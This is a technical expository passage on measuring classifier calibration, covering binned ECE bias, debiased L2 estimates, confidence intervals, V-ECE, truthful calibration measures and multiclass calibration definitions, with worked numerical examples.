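Noise inflates the score of a well-calibrated classifier more than that of a poorly calibrated one. If the true L2 distance is 0.20 and noise adds 0.0025 to its square, the measured distance is 0.206. If the true distance is zero, the same noise raises it to 0.05. Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2022), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, measured this bias in simulations that copied the confidence scores of ten image classifiers, and found it largest for perfectly calibrated models. The bias also affected the choice of recalibration method. When they used the usual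 ECE, with 15 equal-width bins, to choose the best of three methods for each classifier, they chose correctly for three of the ten.

### The sparse bin is the noisy one

For the hospital's 500 patients with a prediction of 0.80, the observed frequency of 0.40 has a standard error of √(0.4 × 0.6/500), or 0.022. If only five patients had that prediction and the observed frequency were the same, the standard error would be 0.22, more than half the gap of 0.40 between the predicted and observed frequencies.

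When few predictions fall in a region, a calibration gap there adds little to the ECE and is also hard to measure. Estimating a frequency of 40% with a standard error of 0.05 takes 96 cases. If the region holds 5% of the predictions, that requires a test set of about 1,900, but if it holds 0.1%, it requires 96,000. Merging the sparse bin with its neighbours reduces the noise but also dilutes the gap. The remaining options are to collect more cases from the region or to assume something about the curve's shape, for example that it is smooth or never falls.

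Detecting miscalibration takes a lot of data, even without any hidden region. Roelofs and colleagues simulated predictions spread evenly over the scale and allowed a test to wrongly flag 5% of calibrated models. The test needed more than 10,000 cases to detect a calibration error of two percentage points. With fewer than 500, it could reliably detect only errors above ten points.

### Too few bins and too many

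Using fewer bins reduces the noise but lets more errors cancel inside each bin. In *Verified Uncertainty Calibration*, Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019) proved that with unlimited data the binned error is never higher than the true error and can be far lower. For any choice of bins and any classifier with continuous predictions, they constructed a case where the true L2 error is at least 0.49 but the binned error is zero, because the errors cancel inside every bin, as they did for the predictions of 0.64 and 0.76.

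They looked for the same effect in a real network that classified ImageNet photographs, after recalibrating its probabilities with a fitted curve. On 25,000 images, 15 bins gave an L2 distance of about 0.02, and finer bins gave at least twice that. They concluded that published errors for such recalibrated models were too low. But noise also raises the estimate as the number of bins grows, unless the estimate is corrected for it. With 25,000 evenly spread predictions, noise contributes 0.010 for 15 bins and 0.026 for 100, so a rise like this shows hidden error only if the noise has been removed from the estimates.

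Roelofs and colleagues found that the binned estimate can err in either direction, and that the best number of bins grows with the sample. Their method, the monotonic sweep, chooses the number from the data by adding equal-mass bins for as long as the observed frequencies rise from each bin to the next. If the true curve never falls, a fall between bins suggests noise. They argue that this assumption holds for models trained in the standard way, where higher confidence should go with a higher chance of being right. The sweep picked the right correction method seven times out of ten.

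No choice of bins solves the problem completely. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* states that, without assumptions about the curve, no estimator of the L2 error is guaranteed to approach the true value as data accumulate. The curve could jump up and down between the observed predictions, and no finite sample would rule that out. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024), a textbook on predictions with statistical guarantees, states that the binned error has assumption-free confidence bounds but can be arbitrarily far from the ECE without bins. A report can therefore make claims about the average gaps in 15 stated bins without assuming anything about the curve, but claims about the curve inside those bins depend on such assumptions.

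### Subtracting the noise

Since the noise adds a known kind of term to the squared L2 distance, one can estimate that term and take it away. Kumar and colleagues brought this method into machine learning from weather forecasting, where researchers had published it in 2012. It has four steps:

1. In each bin, compute the squared gap between the mean prediction and the observed frequency.
2. Estimate the variance of that frequency as ȳ_b(1 − ȳ_b)/(n_b − 1), and subtract it.
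3. Weight the results by mass and add them up.
4. If the total is negative, replace it with zero, then take the square root.

In symbols, the estimate after the third step is

$$\widehat{L_2^2} = \sum_{b=1}^{B}\frac{n_b}{n}\left[(\bar{y}_b-\bar{f}_b)^2-\frac{\bar{y}_b(1-\bar{y}_b)}{n_b-1}\right].$$

For the 500 patients, the squared gap is 0.16 and the correction is 0.24/499, or 0.0005, so the hospital's L2 distance stays at 0.089. With five patients, the correction would be 0.24/4, or 0.06, which would remove more than a third of the squared gap.

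The subtraction removes the average of the noise but not its scatter. For the calibrated classifier with 1,000 predictions and 15 bins, the corrected squared distance averages zero with a standard deviation of 0.001. In about 15% of samples it exceeds 0.001, giving a reported L2 distance above 0.03. The corrected estimate is still better than the uncorrected one, and its advantage grows with the number of bins, B. The average noise is proportional to B, while the scatter is proportional only to √B because positive and negative errors in different bins partly cancel. Kumar and colleagues proved that the number of cases needed for a given accuracy likewise grows with B for the uncorrected estimate and with √B for the corrected one.

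An equally exact correction for the ECE is impossible. Berta and colleagues show this with a model that gives every case a probability of 1/2. If the event's true frequency is θ, the ECE is |θ − 1/2|, which has a corner at θ = 1/2. The average result of any estimator based on n yes/no outcomes is a polynomial in θ, and polynomials are smooth, so no estimator can be right on average for every θ. The squared gap (θ − 1/2)² is a polynomial, so it doesn't have this problem. This is a practical argument for using the L2 distance when data are scarce.

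Debiasing doesn't fix the pooling problem, because errors that cancel inside a bin still cancel. Roelofs and colleagues found the corrected estimate less biased with equal-mass bins than with the more common equal-width bins. The corrected estimate did better than their monotonic sweep for perfectly calibrated models, but for realistic miscalibrated models the sweep's average absolute bias was about 30% lower.

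### A confidence interval for the L2 distance

A single corrected number doesn't show how far it may be from the truth, so Sun and colleagues derived a confidence interval. They start from a close relative of the estimate above. For each case, take the outcome minus the prediction. In each bin, multiply these errors for every pair of different cases and average the products. Two different cases have independent errors, so the average estimates the squared gap without a noise term. (When all predictions in a bin are equal, this gives the same number as the subtraction. For the five patients, both give 0.10.)

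The interval rests on four assumptions:

- The test cases are independent draws, and the model has not trained on them. When Sun and colleagues evaluated an overfitted network on its own training images, its estimated error came out close to zero.
- The calibration curve is smooth, so that nearby predictions have similar observed frequencies.
- Predictions occur all along the scale, and the number of cases in every bin grows as the data grow.
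- The bins are narrow enough for pooling errors to be negligible. For a single probability and a curve of limited steepness, the number of bins must grow faster than the fourth root of the number of cases but more slowly than the number itself.

Concentrated predictions strain the third assumption, and the hospital's two-valued model breaks it outright. (With only two values, though, one can compute a standard interval for each observed frequency.)

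The interval needs a different form near zero because the target is a square. Suppose a bin has a true gap g and a chance error e. The measured square is

$$(g+e)^2 = g^2 + 2ge + e^2.$$

When g is large, the term 2ge dominates the error. This term is positive as often as negative and shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. When g is zero, only e² is left, which is never negative and shrinks in proportion to 1/n. Debiasing centers the e² error on zero, and its spread is still proportional to 1/n, much smaller than when g is large. An interval built for one case has the wrong width for the other, and nobody knows beforehand which case applies.

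Sun and colleagues therefore build the interval for a miscalibrated model, adjust its lower end so that it can't be negative, and decide separately whether to include zero. They include it if the estimate is below a threshold calculated for a perfectly calibrated model. For 1,000 predictions, 15 equal-width bins and a 90% interval, their formula gives a threshold of 0.0013 for the squared distance, so an L2 distance of up to 0.036 is compatible with perfect calibration.

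The bootstrap, the usual way to get error bars, fails when a model is well calibrated. It repeatedly samples the observed cases with replacement and recomputes the calibration error each time. This procedure treats chance gaps between confidence and accuracy in the original data as real, and resampling adds more noise. The recomputed errors are therefore too high, and the resulting interval often excludes the true value.

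In simulations with only 100 cases, the new 90% intervals contained the true value about 90% of the time, while the bootstrap intervals contained it far less often when the error was small. Two other, more conservative resampling methods also reached 90%, but their intervals were wider. In a later check that varied the number of bins, the new intervals fell short of 90% in one setting, where there were only ten bins and the predictions were concentrated near one end of the scale.

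The choice of method can change the conclusion. For a model that predicts Alzheimer's disease, the estimated L2 distance was 4.5%. The bootstrap interval ran from 3.0% to 11.3%, which excludes zero and suggests miscalibration. The new interval ran from 0 to 8.3%, which includes zero but doesn't show that the model is calibrated, since an error of 8% is also compatible with the data. In another experiment, four language models answered 100 multiple-choice questions on business ethics and stated their confidence. Three had an ordinary ECE between 7% and 14% with 20 bins. None of the three was significantly miscalibrated, but this doesn't show that they were calibrated either. If 100 calibrated predictions were spread evenly over 20 bins, noise alone would give an ECE of about 14%.

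With more data, the intervals can be narrow enough to tell models apart. On the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-100, a network corrected by temperature scaling had an L2 distance of 5.2%, with an interval from 4.3% to 6.0%. The same architecture trained with focal loss, which gives less weight to easy examples, had a distance of 7.7%, with an interval from 6.8% to 8.4%.

### Curves without fixed bins

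Isotonic regression determines the bins from the data, assuming that the true curve never falls. It sorts the cases by prediction and starts with each outcome as its own group. It then merges adjacent groups whenever the first has a higher frequency than the second, until the frequencies no longer fall anywhere. Suppose the predictions 0.1, 0.3, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 have the outcomes 0, 1, 0, 1 and 1. The second and third cases are in the wrong order, so they merge into a group with frequency 0.5, and the fitted curve is 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1, 1. The average distance from the predictions to this curve is 0.20, even though these outcomes are no evidence against perfect calibration, because the curve still follows the noise in the outcomes.

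Kernel smoothing replaces the bins with a moving average. The curve's height at a prediction s is

$$\hat{c}(s)=\frac{\sum_i K\bigl(s,f(x_i)\bigr)\,y_i}{\sum_i K\bigl(s,f(x_i)\bigr)},$$

where the weight K is large for predictions close to s and small for distant ones. The result has no jumps at bin boundaries, but one must choose the bandwidth, which is how far the averaging reaches. A narrow bandwidth has the same drawback as too many bins, and a wide one has the same drawback as too few. Smooth ECE, a related measure, settles the matter by a rule. It smooths the differences between outcomes and predictions, averages their absolute size, and uses the bandwidth that equals the resulting error. A badly calibrated model thus gets more smoothing than a good one.

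Cumulative plots need neither bins nor a bandwidth. One sorts the cases by prediction and plots the running total

$$D_k=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\bigl(y_i-f(x_i)\bigr)$$

against the share of cases included so far. Over any stretch of cases, the slope of the line equals the observed frequency minus the mean prediction. A flat stretch therefore means good calibration, and a falling one means predictions that are too high. For the hospital, the line ends at zero after the 9,500 low-risk patients, then drops to −0.02 over the last 5%, with a slope of −0.40. If the model were calibrated, the end of the line would typically be within 0.002 of zero, so the drop is plainly real. *Metrics of calibration for probabilistic predictions* compares binned metrics with cumulative ones, which measure how far such a line strays. The plot shows both the gap and the share of predictions affected, which a reliability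 diagram needs a histogram to do. Its disadvantage is that most people are not used to reading calibration from a slope.

### Measuring error by how much recalibration helps

A model is miscalibrated if relabelling its probabilities, say by turning every 0.80 into 0.40, can improve them. V-ECE, the estimator that Berta and colleagues published in 2026, uses the size of that improvement to measure calibration error. The procedure divides the test data into five parts. It uses four of them to fit a recalibration function, which maps each prediction to a corrected one, and compares the loss before and after correction on the fifth. It repeats this with each part held out in turn and averages the five results.

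With the Brier score as the loss, the improvement under the best possible correction is the squared L2 distance. The ECE requires a special loss that changes with the prediction. For a single event, the estimate then simplifies to

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\operatorname{sign}\bigl(\hat{g}(f(x_i))-f(x_i)\bigr)\,\bigl(y_i-f(x_i)\bigr),$$

where ĝ is the recalibration function. Only its direction matters, that is, whether it moves a prediction up or down. In the hospital example, a function that lowers 0.80 by any amount contributes 0.05 × 0.40 = 0.02, the full error. At 0.02 the predictions are right, so either direction contributes zero on average. A wrong direction can only reduce the average, so the estimate is, on average, at most the true ECE. An ordinary binned ECE has no such limit because it computes the curve and the gaps from the same outcomes.

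This also explains why V-ECE recovers the ECE better than the squared error. Suppose the recalibration function moves a prediction from 0.02 to 0.015 away from the true frequency. The ECE estimate captures the whole 0.02 gap because the direction is right, but the Brier score improves by only 0.02² − 0.015² = 0.000175, or 44% of the squared gap.

Berta and colleagues tested the estimators on the 176 two-class models, eight for each of 22 data sets. For each model, they used a separate machine-learning model to fit a curve relating its predictions to the real outcomes, treated that curve as the true calibration curve, and drew three new sets of outcomes from it. They gave the estimators only the predictions and the new outcomes, for between 947 and 9,632 cases. The median true ECE was 0.012. In the table, a ratio of 1 means that the median estimate was correct, and "too high" is the share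 of estimates above the true value.

| Estimator | ECE: median ratio to truth | ECE: too high | Squared error: median ratio | Squared error: too high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 equal-width bins | 1.33 | 88% | 2.54 | 94% |
| 15 equal-mass bins | 1.21 | 75% | 1.39 | 66% |
| Debiased, equal-width bins | – | – | 0.97 | 45% |
| Isotonic regression | 1.40 | 93% | 2.12 | 95% |
| Smooth ECE | 1.43 | 87% | – | – |
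| Kernel smoothing | 2.20 | 97% | 7.05 | 98% |
| V-ECE | 0.84 | 27% | 0.48 | 16% |

These figures come from the paper's appendix, and its main text differs in places. For instance, V-ECE's median ratio for the squared error is 0.48 in the appendix but 0.37 in the main text. V-ECE's variants, which use other recalibration functions, overestimate the ECE in 6–27% of cases according to the appendix, but in 13–34% according to the main text.

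The text also reports that V-ECE is significantly more accurate than the debiased estimate on the squared error, but in the appendix the difference is not significant. The debiased estimate, a simple subtraction, takes 0.06 milliseconds per 1,000 cases, while V-ECE takes about 1.6 seconds. The debiased estimate therefore looks like the better default for the L2 distance of a single event. The case for V-ECE is stronger when the goal is to estimate the ECE itself, or an error that covers several classes at once. In a second benchmark with 168 classifiers for three or more classes, V-ECE was the most accurate of five methods, recovering 70% of the summed absolute error but only 34% of the squared error. The kernel estimate was more than twice the true value.

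An estimator that overstates the calibration error of every model can still rank the models correctly. Berta and colleagues ranked the eight models for each two-class data set by estimated ECE. The best-calibrated model came first 59% of the time with plain equal-width bins and 32% of the time with V-ECE, compared with the 12.5% expected from guessing.

### Why rankings change with the number of bins

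Ranking models by their measured calibration error can give the wrong order, because noise affects some models more than others. Compare two classifiers on 10,000 cases each, with equal-mass bins. A sharp one gives predictions close to 0.95 for events that happen 92% of the time, and a vague one gives predictions close to 0.61 for events that happen 60% of the time. The measured L2 distance is about √(gap² + Bv/n), where gap is the difference between the average prediction and the event rate, B is the number of bins, n is the number of cases, and v is the variance of the outcomes, which is 0.074 for the sharp classifier and 0.24 for the vague one.

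| Classifier | True L2 | Measured with 20 bins | Measured with 2,000 bins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp: 0.95 → 0.92 | 0.030 | 0.032 | 0.125 |
| Vague: 0.61 → 0.60 | 0.010 | 0.024 | 0.219 |

The vague classifier correctly looks better calibrated with 20 bins, but it looks worse with 2,000 because each bin then holds only five cases and noise outweighs the calibration gaps. The ranking reverses at about 48 bins. With one case per bin, the squared L2 distance equals the full Brier score, so it rewards sharpness as well as calibration.

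Lu, Hartline and colleagues found this reversal in real networks (*Making and Evaluating Calibrated Forecasts*, 2025), as Minderer and colleagues had earlier. They saved six image classifiers at many stages of training, corrected each version by temperature scaling and tested it on the 10,000 images of CIFAR-100. The more accurate versions had lower ECE with 2,000 bins but higher ECE with 20. A ranking by ECE therefore means little without the number of bins. If doubling that number changes the ranking, the data probably can't show which model is better calibrated. Subtracting the noise helps, because the debiased distances in the example would average 0.03 and 0.01 with either number of bins.

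### When a constant beats the truth

Because of the same noise, a forecaster can lower their expected ECE by withholding information. Suppose the true probabilities of 1,000 events are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and a forecaster reports each one exactly. With 15 equal-width bins, the expected ECE is 0.038, as calculated above. A forecaster who always answers 0.5 fills only one bin and has an expected ECE of 0.010. A forecaster who always answers 0.51 is miscalibrated, but still has an expected ECE of only 0.013.

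*A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (Hartline, Hu and Wu, 2025) gives a more extreme example without bins. If the true probabilities lie between 1/3 and 2/3 and never repeat, a forecaster who reports them has only one outcome for each prediction. Each observed frequency is therefore 0 or 1, and the forecaster's ECE is at least 1/3 however many cases there are. But the ECE of a forecaster who always predicts the average probability shrinks towards zero as cases are added. Hartline, Hu and Wu call a measure truthful if its expected value is lowest for someone who reports the true probabilities, so ECE is not truthful. On any data, replacing all the predictions with their average never raises ECE, because it leaves only the difference between the average prediction and the overall frequency of the outcome.

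Lu and colleagues describe a squared version with equal-mass bins that passes. One sorts the cases by prediction, cuts them into m groups of equal size, and computes

$$Q_m=\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\Bigl(\sum_{i\in B_j}\bigl(f(x_i)-y_i\bigr)\Bigr)^2.$$

Q_m weights each bin's squared gap by the square of the bin's mass, whereas the squared L2 distance weights it by the mass itself. With m bins of equal mass 1/m, Q_m is therefore the squared L2 distance divided by m, so values of Q_m for different numbers of bins are not comparable.

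The guarantee follows from adding up variances. If the true probabilities are p_i, the expected value is

$$E[Q_m]=\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\Bigl(\sum_{i\in B_j}\bigl(f(x_i)-p_i\bigr)\Bigr)^2+\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n}p_i(1-p_i).$$

The last term is the noise, which is the same whatever the forecaster reports, because each outcome counts once in whichever bin it falls. The other term is never negative, and honest reporting makes it zero. In the example with 1,000 events and 15 groups, the truthful forecaster has an expected Q of 0.00017, and the constant forecaster has 0.00024 if its identical predictions of 0.5 are split at random. In the ordinary squared L2 distance with equal-width bins, the noise instead grows with the number of occupied bins, so a forecaster gains by using fewer bins.

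When averaged over the classes in the CIFAR-100 experiment, this version ranked the networks in much the same order with 20 bins as with 2,000. Part of that stability comes from its sensitivity to sharpness. For perfectly calibrated classifiers, Q is on average proportional to the Brier score, so the sharper of two calibrated models scores better. This is useful for choosing a good forecaster, but someone who wants to know only whether the probabilities match the frequencies may prefer the debiased distance, which averages zero for both models.

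Hartline and colleagues also propose a truthful measure that doesn't require choosing the number of bins. It splits the predictions in two at a threshold, squares the total error on each side, adds the squares and divides by n². It then averages the result over all thresholds from 0 to 1. For the hospital, the low-risk patients have a total error of zero and the others a total error of 200, so every threshold gives 200²/10,000², or 0.0004. The square root is 0.02, the same as the ECE. Squaring the total errors removes the reward for vague forecasts, but the 40-point gap remains as hard to see as before.

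## Measuring calibration for each class

A classifier that chooses among K classes returns K probabilities that add up to 1, for example 0.7 for cat, 0.2 for dog and 0.1 for toad. The measures described so far apply to one probability at a time. With several classes, we have to choose whether to check only the highest probability, each class's probability separately, or the whole list at once.

### Three definitions

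The predicted probability of class k is f_k(X), the list of these probabilities for all classes is f(X), and the true class is Y. The predicted class ŷ is the one with the highest probability, and that probability is the confidence.

Top-label calibration checks only the confidence. Among the cases with confidence s, the predicted class must be right in a share s of them:

$$P\bigl(Y=\hat y \mid \max_k f_k(X)=s\bigr)=s.$$

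Class-wise calibration applies the two-class definition K times, taking one class against the rest each time:

$$P\bigl(Y=k \mid f_k(X)=s\bigr)=s \quad\text{for every class } k.$$

Full calibration concerns the whole list. Among all pictures with the probabilities (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), 70% must be cats, 20% dogs and 10% toads:

$$P\bigl(Y=k \mid f(X)=q\bigr)=q_k \quad\text{for every class } k \text{ and every list } q.$$

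Widmann and colleagues use tumour grades from 1 to 4 to illustrate why the probabilities of the other classes matter too. The predictions (0.5, 0.3, 0.1, 0.1) and (0.5, 0.1, 0.1, 0.3) have the same top class and confidence, so top-label calibration doesn't distinguish between them. But the probability of a grade 3 or 4 tumour is 20% in the first and 40% in the second.

A fully calibrated classifier also meets the two weaker conditions, but a classifier can meet a weaker condition and fail a stronger one. Gupta and Ramdas (2021), in *Top-label calibration and multiclass-to-binary reductions*, give a simple example. A classifier diagnoses half the patients with disease A and half with disease B, always with 60% confidence. The diagnosis of A is right 20% of the time, and the diagnosis of B is always right. Overall, the diagnoses are right 60% of the time, so top-label calibration holds exactly,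 but class-wise calibration fails badly. The 60% figure is misleading for a patient diagnosed with A, who wants to know how often that particular diagnosis is right.

Gupta and Ramdas therefore separate the cases by predicted class before comparing confidence with accuracy. In their example, the ECE is 0.4 under this stricter check and zero under the one that pools all classes. They call the stricter check "top-label calibration" and the pooled one "confidence calibration", but most papers use both names for the pooled check.

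Real networks show a milder form of this. On CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, a ResNet-50's predictions with 50–60% confidence had about the right accuracy overall. But those predictions were right only about 20% of the time for one predicted class and about 90% of the time for another. Across four networks, separating the cases by predicted class often doubled or tripled the ECE. Some of that increase is probably noise, since each bin then holds about a tenth as many cases. Noise is a bigger concern in a similar comparison by Nixon and colleagues on ImageNet, because its validation set has only 50 photographs per class. There, the ECE after one correction was 0.015 with the classes pooled and 0.181 with the classes separate.

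A classifier can also pass both weaker checks and still fail full calibration. Vaicenavicius and colleagues constructed an example with six equally common predictions. Each row of the table is one prediction, and the number after each arrow is the true frequency of that class:

| Class 1 | Class 2 | Class 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 → 0.5 | 0.3 → 0.4 | 0.1 → 0.1 |
| 0.6 → 0.7 | 0.1 → 0.0 | 0.3 → 0.3 |
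| 0.3 → 0.4 | 0.6 → 0.5 | 0.1 → 0.1 |
| 0.1 → 0.0 | 0.6 → 0.7 | 0.3 → 0.3 |
| 0.3 → 0.2 | 0.1 → 0.2 | 0.6 → 0.6 |
| 0.1 → 0.2 | 0.3 → 0.2 | 0.6 → 0.6 |

The confidence is always 0.6, and the predicted class is right 60% of the time on average. Each class's probabilities are also right on average. For instance, class 1 gets a probability of 0.1 in two rows. It occurs 20% of the time in one and never in the other, which averages to 10%. Yet in every row, two of the three probabilities are off by ten percentage points.

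Lane describes class-wise calibration as more restrictive than top-label calibration, but it doesn't guarantee it. Here is a counterexample with four equally common predictions:

| Prediction | True frequencies |
|---|---|
| (0.4, 0.3, 0.3) | (0.5, 0.2, 0.3) |
| (0.4, 0.5, 0.1) | (0.3, 0.6, 0.1) |
| (0.1, 0.5, 0.4) | (0.2, 0.4, 0.4) |
| (0.1, 0.3, 0.6) | (0.0, 0.4, 0.6) |

Every class passes its own check, but the classifier's confidence is too low in the top row. This is the only row where the confidence is 0.4, and the predicted class there is right half the time. The definitions differ even with two classes, although Vaicenavicius and colleagues state that they coincide. In the earlier example, predictions of 70% and 30% are equally common and both ten points too high, yet the classifier's confidence is always 70% and it is right 70% of the time.

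Sun and colleagues define a series of checks on the k highest probabilities together, from the confidence alone (k = 1) to all of them (k = K). They describe the k = K check as full calibration, but their formula fixes only the sorted probabilities, not the classes they belong to. The six predictions above all sort to (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), so they pass even for k = 3. *Better Uncertainty Calibration via Proper Scores for Classification and Beyond* concludes that "perfect calibration" is ambiguous if it only means that some calibration error is zero.

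### A bad class behind a good average

Suppose a classifier sorts 10,000 cases into three classes. For 9,800 of them it predicts (0.60, 0.39, 0.01), and the classes occur with exactly these frequencies. For the other 200 it predicts (0.05, 0.05, 0.90), but the true frequencies are (0.245, 0.245, 0.51).

| Class | Prediction → frequency, 9,800 cases | Prediction → frequency, 200 cases | ECE | L2 |
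|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 → 0.60 | 0.05 → 0.245 | 0.0039 | 0.028 |
| 2 | 0.39 → 0.39 | 0.05 → 0.245 | 0.0039 | 0.028 |
| 3 | 0.01 → 0.01 | 0.90 → 0.51 | 0.0078 | 0.055 |
| Average | | | 0.0052 | 0.037 |

The third class has a gap of 0.39 on 2% of the cases, so its ECE is 0.02 × 0.39 = 0.0078 and its L2 distance is 0.39 × √0.02 = 0.055. The class-averaged ECE is about half a percentage point. Yet the classifier's predictions of the third class all have 90% confidence, and 51% of them are right.

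The average understates the problem for two reasons. The 200 bad predictions have a weight of only 2% within the third class, and averaging over the classes then reduces their effect further. Adding 97 classes that never occur and always get a probability of zero would lower the average from 0.0052 to 0.00016 without changing the other predictions.

*Scalable Utility-Aware Multiclass Calibration* (Hegazy, Jordan and Dieuleveut, 2025) includes in its definition the option of weighting classes by how often they occur instead of equally. This removes the effect of the 97 empty classes, but it makes the error in a rare class even harder to see. In the example, the third class makes up 2% of the cases, and the weighted average is 0.0040.

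### The ceiling on the class average

The more classes there are, the smaller the class-averaged ECE has to be. The ECE of a single class is at most its base rate plus its mean prediction, the ceiling that applies to any rare event. Write π_k for the base rate of class k and m_k for its mean prediction. Each case belongs to exactly one class, so the base rates add up to 1. Each list of probabilities adds up to 1, so the mean predictions do too. Therefore

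$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\text{ECE}_k \;\le\; \frac{1}{K}\Bigl(\sum_{k=1}^{K}\pi_k+\sum_{k=1}^{K}m_k\Bigr)=\frac{2}{K}.$$

The maximum class-averaged ECE is 0.67 for three classes, 0.02 for 100 and 0.002 for 1,000. A model reaches this maximum if it always gives 100% to a wrong class. With 1,000 classes, such a model has a class-averaged ECE of 0.002, even though its top-label ECE is 1.

The L2 distance has a higher upper bound. A class's L2 distance is at most the square root of its ECE, so the average over classes is at most √(2/K), or 0.045 for 1,000 classes. The model that is always wrong has an average of 0.032 if the classes are equally common and it predicts each equally often.

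The ceiling is also useful for checking published numbers. *Beyond temperature scaling* (Kull, Kängsepp and colleagues, 2019) defines class-wise ECE as an average over the classes. Its results for CIFAR-100 range from 0.17 to 0.47, but an average over 100 classes can't exceed 0.02. The values look like sums over the classes, which can be as high as 2. Dividing them by 100 gives averages of 0.0017 to 0.0047. Adding empty classes shrinks the average but not the sum, so the sum is better for comparing problems with different numbers of classes, as long as it is labeled as a sum.

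Kull and colleagues also show that a top-label check can miss miscalibration in individual classes. They corrected a wide ResNet on CIFAR-10 by temperature scaling, which uses one constant for all classes. A statistical test at the 1% level then no longer rejected top-label calibration (p = 0.017), but it did reject class-wise calibration (p < 0.0001). The probabilities of one class were off in the same direction in every bin, and those of another were off in the opposite direction, so a single constant couldn't correct both. Across 14 combinations of network and data set, vector scaling, which gives each class its own constants, had an average rank of 2.3 on class-wise ECE, against 3.7 for temperature scaling.

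### Static, adaptive and thresholded errors

Nixon and colleagues named the main variants of the class average. Their static calibration error, the version in the table above, uses equal-width bins and weights the classes equally. They say that with unlimited data and bins, it is zero only for a calibrated model. This is true of class-wise calibration but not of full calibration, because the six predictions of Vaicenavicius and colleagues have a static calibration error of zero even though they are not fully calibrated.

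The adaptive calibration error uses R equal-mass bins for each class:

$$\text{ACE}=\frac{1}{KR}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{r=1}^{R} g_{k,r},$$

where g with subscripts k and r is the gap in bin r of class k. As in the hospital example, equal-mass bins can blur the high probabilities of a rare class. With ten bins in the three-class example, the third class's last bin combines the 200 predictions of 0.90 with 800 predictions of 0.01. Its mean prediction is 0.188 and its observed frequency is 0.110. The adaptive error is still 0.0052, but the largest gap drops from 0.39 to 0.078, and the third class's L2 distance drops from 0.055 to 0.025.

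This gets worse with more classes. If a confident classifier chooses among 100 equally common classes, each class gets a high probability in about 1% of the cases and a probability near zero in the rest. With 15 equal-mass bins, each bin holds almost 7% of the cases. All the high probabilities for a class then fall into one bin with many small ones, and the other 14 bins contain only probabilities near zero.

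The thresholded version drops small predictions before computing the error, for example everything up to 0.01. In the three-class example, this removes the 9,800 predictions of 0.01 for the third class. Only the 200 predictions of 0.90 remain, so the third class's ECE rises to 0.39 and the average over the classes to 0.13. A threshold of 0.005 would remove nothing and leave the average at 0.0052, so the result can depend almost entirely on the threshold.

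Thresholding also ignores every error in predictions below the cut-off. If a model gives a group of patients a 0.5% probability of having a disease and 5% of them have it, a threshold of 1% excludes that error. Nixon and colleagues acknowledge that for rare events, such as accidents, the difference between 0.01 and 0.001 can matter more than the difference between 0.3 and 0.301.

Their experiments support measuring all the probabilities more strongly than they support thresholding. Their ranking test with 10 to 50 bins, which favoured equal-mass bins, also covered other choices. The table shows how well the rankings for different numbers of bins agreed (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none):

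| Choice | With | Without |
|---|---|---|
| All probabilities instead of only the confidence | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| Separate classes | 0.55 | 0.41 |
| Threshold | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Squared instead of absolute gaps | 0.43 | 0.54 |

According to Lane, they recommend the adaptive error in general and the thresholded one when there are more than 100 classes. They also recommend squared gaps, but the evidence for that is mixed. Squared gaps made the rankings less stable in this test. In another test, measures with squared gaps gave rankings of ten models that were closer to those from other measures on CIFAR-10 (0.60 against 0.43), but less close on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits (0.19 against 0.35).

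### Giving bad classes more weight

Instead of discarding predictions, one can change how much each bin or class counts. The formula for the imbalanced calibration error, which raises the mass of each bin to a power α, is

$$\frac{\sum_b p_b^{\alpha}\,g_b}{\sum_b p_b^{\alpha}}, \qquad \alpha=-\frac{1}{\ln K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\pi_k\ln\pi_k.$$

The power α is 1 when all classes are equally common and approaches 0 when one class dominates. In the three-class example it is 0.69, which raises the weight of the 200 cases from 2% to 6.4% and the third class's error from 0.0078 to 0.025. The weights now depend on the mix of classes in the test set, so the same model can get a different error on a different mix even if its gaps stay the same. With 1,000 equally common classes, α is 1 and the reweighting leaves the ceiling at 0.002.

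The contraharmonic average leaves the error within each class unchanged but weights each class by its own ECE:

$$\frac{\sum_k \text{ECE}_k^2}{\sum_k \text{ECE}_k}.$$

The contraharmonic average hardly helps with three classes, where it is 0.0059 and the plain average is 0.0052. With many classes, it can make a large difference. If one class out of 1,000 has an ECE of 0.01 and each of the others has 0.0001, the plain average is 0.00011 and the contraharmonic average is 0.0010. But it also gives more weight to a class whose ECE is high by chance.

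Silva Filho and colleagues suggest reporting the highest ECE of any class. This identifies the third class in the example, but the value is only 0.0078 because the 200 cases still have a weight of 2% within their class. They also mention averaging each class's largest gap, which gives 0.26 here. This larger value is easy to notice, but it can come from a handful of cases.

| Measure | Three-class example |
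|---|---|
| Class-averaged ECE, equal-width or ten equal-mass bins | 0.005 |
| The same, weighted by class frequency | 0.004 |
| Contraharmonic average | 0.006 |
| Highest ECE of any class | 0.008 |
| Imbalanced calibration error, averaged over classes | 0.017 |
| Highest L2 distance of any class | 0.055 |
| Class average after dropping predictions up to 0.01 | 0.133 |
| Average of each class's largest gap | 0.260 |

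The values differ by a factor of 65 for the same predictions. The L2 distance of the worst class is a reasonable compromise. It needs no threshold, is seven times that class's ECE, and still gives little weight to a gap estimated from five cases.

### Estimating the error of the whole list

Measuring full calibration by binning requires grouping cases whose whole lists of probabilities are similar. For three classes, the possible lists form a triangle, which can be cut into smaller triangles. Ten divisions along each side give 100 cells. Each further class multiplies the number by ten, so ten classes require a billion cells. CIFAR-10 has ten classes but only 10,000 test images, so nearly all the cells would be empty. Most of the others would hold a single image, so the observed frequency of each class in those cells could only be 0 or 1.

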